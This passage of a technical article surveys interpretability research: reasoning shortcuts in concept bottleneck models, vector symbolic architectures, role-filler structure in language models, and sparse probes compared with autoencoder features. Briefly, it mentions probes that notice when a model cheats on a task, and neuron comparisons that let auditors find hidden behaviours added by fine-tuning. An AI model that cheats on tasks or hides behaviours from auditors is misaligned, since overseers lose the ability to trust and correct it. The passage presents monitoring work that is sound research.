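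It stops working when the data leave out combinations. In another version of digit addition, the training pictures covered only 16 of the 100 pairs. The even digits appeared only in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd digits only in 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. A model can read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 and still get the even digits' sums right, and the odd digits can be reassigned in a similar way. Solving the equations gives six assignments for the even digits and six for the odd digits, so 36 in total, although the paper counts 49.

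The table reports digit F1 scores, in per cent, for models that process each digit separately. The entropy term rewards a model for using all ten digits equally often.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for the digits 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
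| Entropy term and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With nothing added, the models scored between 85% and 99% on the sums but got almost every digit wrong. Digit accuracy so far below the 10% expected from guessing shows that the digits were systematically swapped, not just unclear. Reconstruction could not prevent this, because the swapped digits are still ten different digits.

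More surprisingly, labels for 4 and 9 alone hardly helped two of the three methods. These labels should be enough, because the equations determine all the other digits once 4 and 9 have the right values. But the theory describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. The researchers also chose their settings by accuracy on the sums, as is usual, and this does not favour models with better concepts.

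Adding a second task was much more reliable. In a test with only the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3, models that learned addition alone scored 0% on the digits, and models that learned multiplication alone scored between 38% and 78%. Learning both at once raised all three methods to at least 98%. Addition allows a shortcut that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, but multiplication rules it out because the product of 1 and 3 would come out as 0 instead of 3. In practice, it is difficult to find a second task that uses the same concepts and has a known rule.

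In the driving task, DeepProbLog scored 71.4% on the actions but only 39.4% on the concepts. The entropy term raised the concept score to 48.1%. Concept labels raised it to 60.5%, but the action score fell to 68.2%. The models still failed on the concepts for turning left, where some of the labels were wrong.

Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a test suite of tasks for studying shortcuts, in 2024. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 overview that the true concepts determine the answer in all rsbench tasks. Wrong concepts on rsbench therefore don't make up for a missing one, as they could in the biopsy example. Bortolotti and colleagues found shortcuts across various tasks, including driving.

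### Comparing families of models

Impurity scores allow some comparison between designs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied them to models given different amounts of information about the concepts, from bottleneck models with a label for every concept to variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild pictures without labels. Some of these autoencoders are also trained to make their hidden dimensions independent.

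Bottleneck models had the lowest impurity on both the oracle and the niche score. Labels alone did not guarantee low impurity, since *concept whitening*, which uses labelled examples to align a layer's axes with concepts, was at least as impure as methods without concept labels. Autoencoders with no supervision had purer individual units than those with weak supervision, but the order was reversed on the niche score. The overall ranking stayed the same when the concepts were correlated.

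The test on bird pictures also included embedding models. One of them, IntCEM, had an oracle impurity of 8.7, about twice that of the bottleneck models. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since a block of dimensions gives the helper networks more information than a single number does. But much of it is probably real, given Parisini and colleagues' separate analysis of the blocks.

In the driving task, concept labels mattered more than the choice between a rule and a learned classifier. A bottleneck model with concept labels and extra unlabelled units scored 62.1% on the concepts, and DeepProbLog with labels scored 60.5%. Without labels, DeepProbLog scored more than 20 points lower.

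None of these experiments applies the same localisation test to an ordinary classifier and a neuro-symbolic model of similar size. The autoencoders have no assigned concepts, but they learn a different task. Koh and colleagues' comparison on the bird pictures comes closer because both models used the same image network, but the probes on the standard network could combine all its dimensions. The comparison therefore shows how much concept information each layer had, but not how few dimensions held it.

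The two kinds of model can only be compared indirectly, because the results for language models are mostly F1 scores of sparse probes, while those for concept units are impurity scores on small sets of images, and there is no way to convert one into the other. The evidence supports the claim that labels make a named unit in the designed layer much more likely to contain the right concept. It gives no reason to expect concepts to be more localised in the layers beneath than in those of an ordinary network.

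## How can a symbol be spread over every dimension and still be recovered?

A *vector symbolic architecture* (VSA) distributes each symbol's information across all the components of a long vector, as Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) explain in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware*. It has no named units. A few fixed algebraic operations combine these vectors into descriptions and take the descriptions apart. The symbols are still exact because the designer keeps a list of which vector stands for which symbol.

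### Symbols as random vectors

This list is the *codebook*, and its vectors are usually random. In one common version, each of the $N$ entries is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is the share of positions where they agree minus the share where they differ. Two random vectors agree in about half their positions, so their cosine is close to 0, with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions. This makes them nearly *orthogonal* (at right angles). *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) reports that the angle between random vectors of 10,000 real numbers is almost certain to be within five degrees of a right angle. As in superposition, a space can hold far more nearly orthogonal vectors than it has dimensions.

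*Bundling* represents a set by adding its members' vectors. The bundle red + cube has a cosine of about 0.71 with each member and about 0 with every other symbol. Like a set of yes-or-no concept units, bundling alone cannot distinguish a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball.

*Binding* solves this by multiplying two vectors entry by entry, which the symbol $\odot$ denotes. The product resembles neither of its inputs. The scene with the red cube becomes

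$$s = \text{red} \odot \text{cube} + \text{blue} \odot \text{ball}.$$

Since $1 \times 1$ and $(-1) \times (-1)$ are both 1, any vector multiplied by itself gives a vector of ones. Multiplying by "red" a second time therefore undoes the binding. This is *unbinding*, and it answers the question of which shape is red:

$$\text{red} \odot s = \text{cube} + \text{red} \odot \text{blue} \odot \text{ball}.$$

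The last term is nearly orthogonal to everything in the codebook, so it acts as noise. A final step, *clean-up*, compares the result with each shape in the codebook and returns the closest. The result has a cosine of about 0.71 with "cube" and about 0 with "ball", so clean-up returns the exact vector for "cube" even though half of its input was noise. The same steps applied to the vector for the swapped scene would return "ball".

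The same algebra works for analogies. In an example by Pentti Kanerva, one of the field's founders, a record for the United States is the bundle name $\odot$ USA + capital $\odot$ Washington + currency $\odot$ dollar, and Mexico has a matching record. Multiplying the two records gives nine terms, one of which reduces to dollar $\odot$ peso because "currency" cancels. Multiplying the product by "dollar" then gives "peso" plus eight noise terms, so one can find Mexico's equivalent of the dollar without mentioning currency. But records with $R$ fields produce $R^2$ terms, so the right answer has a cosine of only about $1/R$ with the result. With ten fields this is 0.1, which the best of a thousand wrong candidates would often reach by chance in 1,000 dimensions.

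### Tensor products and holographic representations

Smolensky's tensor product, described earlier, is an older form of binding that keeps more information. The variable, such as "object on the left", is called the *role*, and its value, such as "cube", the *filler*. The products of the entries of the filler vector $f$ and the role vector $r$ form a matrix, and a structure is the sum of such matrices:

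$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top.$$

To recover the filler of role $j$, one multiplies by a vector $u_j$ whose dot product is 1 with $r_j$ and 0 with every other role:

$$T u_j = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j.$$

Recovery is exact and needs no clean-up, provided that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. But the representation grows quickly, since binding two vectors of length 512 gives 262,144 numbers and binding a third gives 134 million.

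VSAs compress the matrix back to the original length. Entry-by-entry multiplication keeps only its diagonal. *Holographic reduced representations*, which Plate developed in the 1990s, use normally distributed entries with variance $1/N$ and add up the matrix along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. This operation is *circular convolution*, and a similar sum approximately reverses it:

$$c_j = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} b_k\, a_{(j-k) \bmod N}, \qquad a_j \approx \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} b_k\, c_{(k+j) \bmod N}.$$

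Even with a single pair, the recovered vector has a cosine of only about 0.71 with the original, so holographic representations always need clean-up.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020), in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, connect these dense vectors to localised codes. Let $a$ be a list with one position per symbol, and let the columns of $\Phi$ be the codebook vectors. Then $x = \Phi a$ is the dense vector for whatever symbols are active in the list. If $y = \Psi b$ comes from another list and codebook, binding gives

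$$(x \odot y)_i = \sum_{l,k} \Phi_{il} \Psi_{ik}\, a_l b_k.$$

The right-hand side contains every product $a_l b_k$, so dense binding is a compressed tensor product of two localised lists. If few symbols are active and the vectors are long enough, the lists can be recovered exactly. A dense VSA therefore uses superposition by design and, unlike in learned superposition, the designer knows every direction.

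### One active entry per block

A *sparse block code* divides the vector into blocks of equal length and sets exactly one entry in each block to 1 and the rest to 0. The vector can therefore be written as a list of the active entry's position in each block, counting from 0. In *Factorizers for Distributed Sparse Block Codes*, Hersche, Terzić and colleagues (2023) define binding as adding these positions and unbinding as subtracting them, both modulo the block length, so counting returns to 0 after the last position.

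A vector with four blocks of length five has 20 entries. If a role has positions (1, 3, 0, 2), its first block is 0 1 0 0 0.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Filler | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Bound pair (sum modulo 5) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bound pair minus role | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The same after losing block 3 | 4 | 4 | lost | 1 |

In the first block, 1 + 4 = 5, which wraps around to 0. Subtracting the role gives −1, which wraps around to 4, the original filler value. If a fault erases one block, the other three still match the filler. A random wrong filler would match all three with probability 1 in 125. That chance is low enough for a codebook of ten symbols, but a codebook of several hundred needs more blocks.

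Adding positions is the same as circular convolution within each block, because convolving a block with one whose third position is active shifts it by that position. Frady and colleagues also tried binding sparse vectors without a block structure, but this always lost some information. With blocks, every active input entry helps determine an active output entry, so unbinding is exact.

Only 4 of the 20 entries are active for each symbol, but the code is not localised, because each entry is active for about a fifth of all symbols and identifying one symbol requires all four blocks.

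### Capacity, cost and robustness

Schlegel and colleagues measured how many dimensions different VSAs need to store 15 items in one vector and retrieve them almost perfectly from a codebook of 1,000. The items were either single symbols or bound pairs.

| Code | Dimensions for 15 symbols | Dimensions for 15 pairs | Steps to bind two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, entries ±1, bundle rounded to ±1 | 790 | 780 | $N$ |
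| Dense, entries ±1, bundle left as whole numbers | 470 | 490 | $N$ |
| Holographic reduced representation | 510 | 520 | $N \log N$ |
| Dense, each entry an angle | 330 | 340 | $N$ |
| Sparse blocks | 320 | 410 | at most $N$ |

Rounding the bundle keeps only the sign of each sum. In theory, this increases the number of dimensions needed by a factor of about $\pi/2$, or 1.57, which fits the first two rows well.

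Sparse blocks need the fewest dimensions for single symbols, but they need 28% more for pairs, while the dense codes hardly change. Schlegel and colleagues suspect this happens because the bundle fills up. They used about $\sqrt{N}$ blocks, so a vector of 410 dimensions has about 20 active entries. Bundling 15 of these vectors would make roughly half of all positions active. A single symbol takes about 88 bits of memory, compared with 780 for the first dense code, but most of this advantage disappears in a bundle.

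The number of dimensions doesn't fully measure the resources a code needs, because an angle takes more memory than a single bit. Frady and colleagues used both kinds of code to build classifiers for 121 real datasets. Both reached an average accuracy of 80%, with about 500 neurons for the sparse code and 750 for the dense one. However, sparse blocks allow fewer distinct vectors. With 20 entries there are 625 block codes, compared with 4,845 ways to choose any four active entries and more than a million vectors of ±1.

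Robustness matters most when a neural network produces the vectors, because its outputs are only approximately right. Hersche and colleagues studied this for *factorisation*, which means finding both parts of a bound pair when neither is known. Two codebooks of 1,000 symbols each give a million possible pairs. Factorisation algorithms avoid checking them all by starting with a bundle of all candidates for each part, unbinding one guess to improve the other, and repeating. Existing algorithms for dense codes lost up to 16.22% in accuracy on vectors that an image network had produced from natural pictures. Their algorithm for block codes could replace the output layer of several image classifiers while keeping accuracy within 4.46% of the original. This is evidence for block codes, but the algorithms also differ, so the codes may not explain the whole gap.

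### Solving Raven's matrices

Raven's progressive matrices are an intelligence test in which eight pictures in a three-by-three grid follow hidden rules, and the test-taker chooses the missing ninth. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that combined a neural network with a VSA and set a record in 2022 on two versions of the test made for computers.

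Each object in a picture has one of 5 types, 6 sizes, 10 colours and 22 positions, which makes 6,600 combinations. The designers gave each of the 43 types, sizes, colours and positions a random vector of 512 entries. They represented an object by multiplying the vectors for its type, size, colour and position, and a picture with several objects by bundling the objects' vectors. They then trained an image network, ResNet-18, to output a 512-entry vector as close as possible to the correct bundle. The codebook of 43 vectors stayed fixed, so the network had to learn the designers' code.

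Comparing the output with all 6,600 object vectors gives probabilities for each attribute of each object. The reasoning part of the system converts these probabilities back into vectors, so testing a rule takes a few algebraic operations instead of a search through every combination of values. The system answered 87.7% of questions correctly on the RAVEN dataset and 88.1% on I-RAVEN, and reasoned about 100 times faster than earlier neuro-symbolic systems.

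Using one output unit per combination would have required 6,600 units, more than twelve times as many. The system also needs only one network to describe all the objects in a picture, unlike the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, and has about a sixth as many trainable parameters as designs that use two networks.

However, the image network could not recognise an object whose combination of attributes was missing from training, even if it had seen every attribute in other objects. Binding is probably the cause, because it makes the vector for a red square nearly orthogonal to those for a red triangle and a blue square. Learning to produce those two vectors therefore doesn't help the network produce the one for a red square. An encoding that added attribute vectors as well as multiplying them raised accuracy on new combinations to as much as 72%. The network had no problem with new groupings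 of familiar objects, since bundling preserves similarity.

### Why a probe on one dimension finds nothing

The same property prevents a probe from detecting a bound concept. Suppose a vector of 1,024 entries holds one object, colour $\odot$ shape, and the codebook contains "red", "blue" and 1,000 shapes. At any position, "red" has a fixed sign, but each shape multiplies it by its own random sign. The entry is therefore 1 for about half of red objects and −1 for the other half, and the same is true of blue objects.

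A probe restricted to one position does little better than guessing. Its accuracy is exactly 50% at positions where "red" and "blue" have the same sign. At the others it averages about 51%, because the random signs of 1,000 shapes do not balance perfectly, and the best position reaches about 55%. A linear probe on all 1,024 dimensions can memorise many of the training combinations, but it performs at chance on shapes it has never seen, because a random vector multiplied by "red" has the same distribution as one multiplied by "blue".

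Anyone with the codebook can still recover the colour every time. Multiplying the object's vector by the vector for "red" gives a result that exactly matches one of the shape vectors if the object is red, and none of them if it is blue. The object's vector fully encodes the colour, but decoding it requires the codebook's shape vectors. A k-sparse probe doesn't have access to them, so its result would wrongly suggest that the concept is absent.

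A sparse probe can find a symbol even when it is spread over every dimension. If the vector held only the colour, half of its positions would separate red from blue perfectly, so the probe would need only one dimension. Binding "red" to a fixed role such as "colour" wouldn't change this, because the role flips the same signs for every object. Binding a concept to something that varies does hide it, so a probe can fail because of how a concept is combined with others, even when the code for the concept itself is simple.

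### Translating a language model into a VSA

Researchers have begun to ask whether language models, which nobody designed as VSAs, can be read in the same terms. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained a network to translate a model's internal state into a code with 4,096 entries of ±1 and a codebook of 2,996 concepts. They used analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso". The language model received the text without its last word, and the target for the translation was

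$$\text{Denmark} \odot \text{krone} + \text{Mexico} \odot \text{peso}.$$

The translating network took as input the residual stream at the final token, condensed from the second half of the model's layers. The fit was best for Llama 3.1 8B, where the predicted code had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the target and matched 94% of its signs.

To find out whether the state contained "peso", the researchers multiplied the predicted code by "Mexico" and compared the result with the codebook. Across six models, from GPT-2 to Llama 4 Scout, the missing word ranked first in 83% of cases. But the probe found no concept at all for 88% of mathematical analogies, compared with 5.5% of factual analogies and 1.1% of those about word forms.

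The success rate is hard to interpret because the test used the same word pairs as the training and changed only the wording around them. A translating network with at least 55 million parameters could have learned that Mexico goes with peso, and added "peso" to the code whether or not the language model had computed it. This could explain why, when the right word was not among Llama 4 Scout's five most likely next words, the probe still found both it and its partner 70% of the time. Bronzini and colleagues attribute this result to knowledge that the model holds but fails to output. Both explanations fit, and testing the probe on word pairs that were not in its training data would help to distinguish them.

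The fit was also much weaker on ordinary questions about Wikipedia articles, with a cosine of 0.44 and 70% of signs correct (guessing would give 50%). The translation works in only one direction, so the researchers could not edit the code and see whether the model's answer changed. Even a perfect translation would show only that the model's state contains enough information to build the code, not that the state has the structure of a VSA.

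### Fillers and roles inside language models

Two papers from August 2026 test that structure more directly. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate a network's internal vector by the formula

$$E = W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Bigr) + b.$$

For "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. The researchers choose the roles, and training finds the vectors $f_i$ and $r_i$, the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ that bring $E$ closest to the network's own vectors. They then replace the network's vector with $E$ and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

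The first tests used small networks that reverse a list of letters. When each role gave a letter's position counted from both ends, the formula preserved at least 99.98% of correct answers in all ten copies of the network. When all letters had the same role, it did poorly, as expected for a task that depends on order. Defining each role by the neighbouring letters also worked less well, even though this gave 729 roles instead of 21, so the good fit does not come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

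The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the whole variable part of the input at every layer. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. The replacement worked best when the formula for each word included all the words before it and used roles designed for the task, such as "adjective describing the object".

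The researchers also edited single pairs of word and role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as it would for the input "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the intended change occurred 90.3% of the time on average. Each edit changes every number in the vector, so it does not require finding a few dimensions that hold the word. Editing the vector at a word's own position was nearly enough to replace that word with another, but moving a word to a new role also required edits at other positions in the text.

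The strongest evidence that the models combine roles and fillers systematically comes from testing the formula on pairs that the researchers left out when fitting it. If the formula merely stored a separate vector for every pair, such as "dogs as object", $n$ new pairs could be assigned to their places only by guessing, with a success rate of $1/n!$. The formula did much better than this for all the networks except one small one and GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic.

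McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from the model's vector for the full stop. For GPT-OSS-20b, it reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the vectors the formula produced. They conclude that the model contains a noisy version of a cleaner symbolic structure. The result is less convincing than it looks, because the formula receives the sentence itself and can put back words that the model's vector has lost.

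In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) found that, for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of models that produce sentence embeddings and over 60% in those of language models. In small networks that copy or reverse digits, replacing the real vectors with the formula's approximations preserved 99.97% of the outputs.

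The fitted formula also gives the weights of a linear probe without further training, because unbinding a role is a linear operation. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones. In some of the small networks, both kinds of probe failed to read certain digits, but the network's own decoder still produced the whole sequence from the formula's vector. Information that a linear probe cannot find may therefore still be available to the network.

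The formula doesn't determine how many dimensions a concept occupies. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major VSAs are special cases of it, so a good fit doesn't show which one a model uses. Localised codes are special cases too. With suitable vectors, the letter pair "CA" becomes (3, 1), with one dimension for each position. If every role and filler vector has a single active entry, the tensor product has one unit for each combination, like the 16-unit code for coloured shapes. The matrix $W$ can then rotate any of these codes into one that uses every dimension. Measuring how widely a model spreads "dogs as object" would require comparing the entries of $W(f \otimes r)$ for that pair with those of the same vector after random rotations.

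## What does localisation change for reading concepts out of a model?

Reading a concept out of a model means building a detector that takes the model's hidden dimensions as input, for example to flag harmful text or notice when a model cheats on a task. If the concept is localised, one neuron or a few learned features may be enough, and people can check what the detector responds to. But in most comparisons so far, a classifier trained on the whole layer is more accurate, and small detectors can fail badly on new kinds of input.

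### What a small probe saves

A small probe can need fewer labelled examples because it has fewer weights to estimate. To see how much this matters, take the concentrated and spread codes from the earlier made-up example and widen the layer to 1,024 dimensions. The concentrated code still has a single entry of 2, while the spread code now has 1,024 entries of 0.0625, so both vectors still have length 2. Suppose the full probe weights each dimension by its mean difference across $n$ labelled examples. The random errors in these weights add up, and the probe's accuracy is about

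$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{4 + 1024/n}}\right).$$

The small probe uses only the dimension with the largest mean difference.

| Code | Labelled examples | One dimension | All 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 20 | 98% | 70% |
| Concentrated | 1,000 | 98% | 96% |
| Spread | 20 | 52% | 70% |
| Spread | 1,000 | 52% | 96% |

With 20 labels, the small probe is far better if the concept is concentrated and far worse if it is spread. With 1,000 labels, its advantage on concentrated concepts almost disappears, and its disadvantage on spread concepts is even larger.

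Reading a concept from fewer dimensions saves only a modest amount of computation. A linear probe on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs about two million times as many. Reading a neuron takes no extra computation, because the model already computes its activation. A sparse autoencoder can need more computation than a full probe, since some designs compute every feature in the dictionary to find the active ones. Small probes do save storage. Storing raw activations for later analysis takes one number per token for a neuron, compared with 4,096 for the whole stream.

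Easier inspection is a more important advantage. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes detect correlations rather than causes, and a short list of readable features can help researchers see that a correlation is irrelevant. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the dataset and found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

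However, an ordinary probe could have revealed this without the autoencoder. When run on 2.8 million tokens of other text, the probe also scored highest on punctuation. The autoencoder feature was more convenient because public websites already offer descriptions and examples for many features, but the descriptions can be wrong. One feature detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

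### Learned features against the whole layer

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether probes work better when trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from the sport an athlete plays to whether a headline made the front page. Most of their results come from Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. For each text, they took the residual stream at the last token and converted it into SAE features. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose mean activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them.

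The alternatives were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one whose probe scores highest by luck, so the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the best one on validation data and uses it on new data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options improved the final result. This approach needs reliable validation data, so in tests with wrong labels or shifted inputs they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations.

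| Setting | What varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted inputs | Eight tasks with changed language, names or style | Usually worse |

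In the first setting, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. An extra option can make the result worse because a probe sometimes does well on the validation data by chance.

The result with few labels is the most surprising, because small probes should help most there. Choosing the right features also takes labels, which may partly explain the result. The concepts may also be spread over many features, since probes with more features did better on average. The researchers add that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a small advantage. Their experiment didn't include probes on single neurons, so it is evidence against current SAE features more than against sparse probing in general. Eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 showed a slight improvement over time, but it was not statistically significant.

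An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes. It combined information from all the tokens in a text by taking each feature's maximum, and did the same with each raw coordinate for the comparison. Taking a coordinate's maximum makes little sense in the residual stream, where single coordinates seldom have a meaning of their own. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a fairer alternative. If $x_t$ is the stream at token $t$, their probe computes

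$$\sum_t \text{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v),$$

where training finds both vectors. The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ reads the concept.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the alternatives on 2.2% of the datasets. Taking maximums over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the alternatives included a fairer probe of the raw coordinates. The paper mentions 60 datasets, but these percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the comparison depends on a few datasets. Still, the experiment shows that treating raw coordinates unsuitably can make a learned feature look better than it is.

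### A feature for "living room" that misses French

One of the tests with shifted inputs was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. They also translated the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English phrase and did not activate on the French one.

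The researchers considered whether the eight-feature probe had failed because it included irrelevant features, such as one for materials in scientific experiments. They had a language model rank the features by relevance and dropped the less relevant ones. Keeping only the best feature raised the AUC on the French sentences by 0.024, much less than translation had lowered it. The main problem was that the relevant feature detected an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

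Nobody testing the probe only on English sentences would have noticed that it was tied to one language. Some localised concepts do span languages, and Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Llama for plural nouns in several of them. But an English description of a feature doesn't show whether the feature works in French.

One test did favour the smallest probe. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of its labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained several probes on the original labels and scored them against the vote. On the sentences where the vote and the label differed, the probe on a single SAE feature did best, a probe with 128 features came second, and logistic regression on the whole layer did considerably worse. A probe with one feature probably has too few weights to learn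 the labelling mistakes.

But all three had about the same accuracy on the full test set. If the single feature did better on the disputed sentences, it must have done worse on the rest. So it was useful for finding suspicious labels, but not for judging grammar in general.

### Splitting and absorption

A learned feature can also miss cases because of *feature splitting*, in which an autoencoder divides one concept into several narrower features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that split "begins with the letter L" into one feature for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". A probe on both features works much better than a probe on either one alone, which misses many words. A jump in F1 when a probe goes from $k$ to $k + 1$ features can therefore reveal splitting.

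*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A feature seems to match a concept but stays inactive in some cases where the concept is present, and a more specific feature activates instead. This happens when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the model represents these two properties as perpendicular directions of length 1, $s$ for "starts with S" and $t$ for "short". For the word "short", the stream then contains $s + t$.

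An autoencoder can rebuild this vector from two features, one along $s$ and one along $t$, each with an activation of 1. It can also use a single feature along $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ with an activation of 1.41. Both options rebuild the vector perfectly, but training penalises the sum of the activations, which is 2 for the first option and only 1.41 for the second. It therefore favours the single feature. The "starts with S" feature then has to be inactive on "short", which the autoencoder can achieve by computing

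$$\text{ReLU}(s \cdot x - t \cdot x).$$

This gives 1 for most words that start with S and 0 for "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy experiment with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with another that was present in 25%. The autoencoder's feature for the more common one stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present. Used to detect the more common feature, it would miss a fifth of the cases but give no false alarms.

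In Gemma 2 2B, one feature detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not respond to "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead. The direction this second feature adds to the residual stream was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but the second feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Once the "starts with S" component was removed from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information that someone reading only the main feature would miss.

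"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and none of the Gemma SAEs matched a linear probe at recognising first letters. A probe on the whole residual stream can measure the "starts with S" direction whichever feature supplies it. Adding features to a sparse probe fixes the split between "l" and "L", but adding the "short" feature recovers only variants of that one word. Changing the number of active features mostly trades one kind of error for another, since SAEs with few active features missed more cases and those with many gave more false alarms.

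Absorption comes from the autoencoder's training penalty, so it is not evidence that the model's own neurons have the same gaps. The "living room" feature may be split by language, with a separate feature for the French phrase, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not establish this.

### Neurons as detectors without labels

Probes and learned features both require extra training. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's existing neurons can detect harmful text without such training. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that most activate each neuron, automated descriptions of it, and the words it promotes according to the J-lens. The selection used no labelled examples of harmful text.

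The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Keyword search is a weak baseline, because people can write harmful text without the expected words. The comparison with trained classifiers is more informative and shows that labels are still worth collecting. A neuron is most useful before labels exist, such as when a new kind of misuse appears. However, Shone and Dunlap note that a neuron's description may depend on the dataset used to produce it.

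Neurons also make it easier to compare two versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had introduced. The comparison is simple because fine-tuning keeps the same neurons and, they found, reuses their existing functions.

SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a security research project that combines small detectors with logical rules. Each detector looks for the activation pattern of a narrow element, such as "create content" or "personal information", and a rule can combine these elements to detect phishing. The researchers hope to build an open library of such rules, like those that already exist for detecting malware. The article describes activation analysis as language-independent. This may hold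 for some concepts, but the "living room" feature shows that it needs testing for each one. A rule that requires several elements at once also fails whenever any of the detectors misses its element.

### Connecting activations to an ontology

An *ontology* is a formal description of concepts and how they relate. Some neuro-symbolic research uses probes to connect a trained network to an ontology without changing the network. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite use small classifiers called *mapping networks* to translate a network's internal state into concepts from an ontology. A reasoning program can then use these concepts to justify the network's output.

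For example, an ontology based on the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals describes a stop sign as an octagon with a red ground and a white "stop" symbol. If mapping networks find all three concepts in the original network's activations, the program can conclude that the picture shows a stop sign and give the reasons. If the original network gave a different answer, either it or one of the mapping networks is wrong. Even when the answers agree, the original network may have reached its answer on a different basis.

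The designer also has to decide which layer to read. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the standard probes did best there on average, although another layer may suit a particular concept better. de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, use a procedure called *input reduce* that avoids choosing a single layer in advance. It trains a mapping network with ten hidden units and an L1 penalty, and ranks each input unit by its largest absolute weight. It repeats this across a set of layers to find a small group of units, which can come from several layers, from which the concept can be read.

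Searching across several layers suits a concept whose parts appear at different depths, such as a colour in an early layer and a symbol in a late one. Because this search covers more units than a single-layer search, it is more likely to select units that match the concept by chance, so the shuffled-label control matters even more.

### Naming neurons by logical reasoning

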